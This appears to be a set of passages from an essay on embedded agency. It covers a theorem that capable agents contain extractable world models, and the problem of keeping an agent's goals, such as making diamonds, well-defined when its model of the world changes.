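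For a transition with true probability $p$, the error in the extracted probability $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. An agent that cares only about the next step may reveal nothing. If it wants the door open now, it will push whether the chance of success is 30% or 90%, as long as pushing is its best option.

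Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully observe. In all these results, the outsider extracts the model by giving the agent different goals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is about what information an agent's memory must contain when the agent has to infer its task from experience.

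The theorem of Richens and colleagues describes a dualistic agent, a function from histories and goals to actions, and an environment that is a table taking those actions as input. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out an anvil that permanently destroys the agent. The goals are written in terms of the environment's states, so the theorem assumes that ontology identification is already solved. It shows that a capable agent's choices contain accurate information about how those states change, but not what concepts the agent uses internally or whether it plans with a model.

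### Whether the problem comes from being embedded

One can object that this problem has little to do with the agent being part of the world. Arbital's diamond maker has unlimited computing power and a processor that nothing in the world can affect, yet nobody knows how to write its goal. The same problem would arise for AIXI if it were designed to maximise diamonds instead of reward.

A commenter on Arbital's page goes further and calls the problem "an artifact of the toy example". The commenter argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition straight into the agent's model. An agent could instead learn what "diamond" or "programmer" means from experience, then work out what the word refers to in the same way after its model of physics changes. The commenter still accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

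Learning a concept such as "diamond" would make crises less frequent, since a learned concept can change along with the rest of the model. The difficulty would then be finding a learning method that picks out diamonds and not pictures of diamonds. An agent that is unsure could ask its programmers, but if its goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may no longer know whom to ask after its model changes.

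Dualistic agents face this problem too, as the objection says, but being embedded makes it harder to solve in advance. De Blanc suggests that programmers could translate a goal into every model on the agent's list before they switch the agent on. That could work if the list is complete, but an embedded agent's list leaves out the true world, and the agent may later need models that nobody has thought of.

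An embedded agent will also need to translate its goals more often. Because it relies on simplified models, it may change how it represents diamonds just to save memory, long before it discovers new physics. Even with the right physics and a perfect definition of diamond, it may be unable to calculate how much diamond a plan would produce, and would have to estimate the amount with a rougher model.

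An embedded agent's sensors are part of the world it is learning about. De Blanc's maps can connect the old model to the new one only if the set of possible observations stays fixed, and it doesn't when the agent replaces its camera with an X-ray detector.
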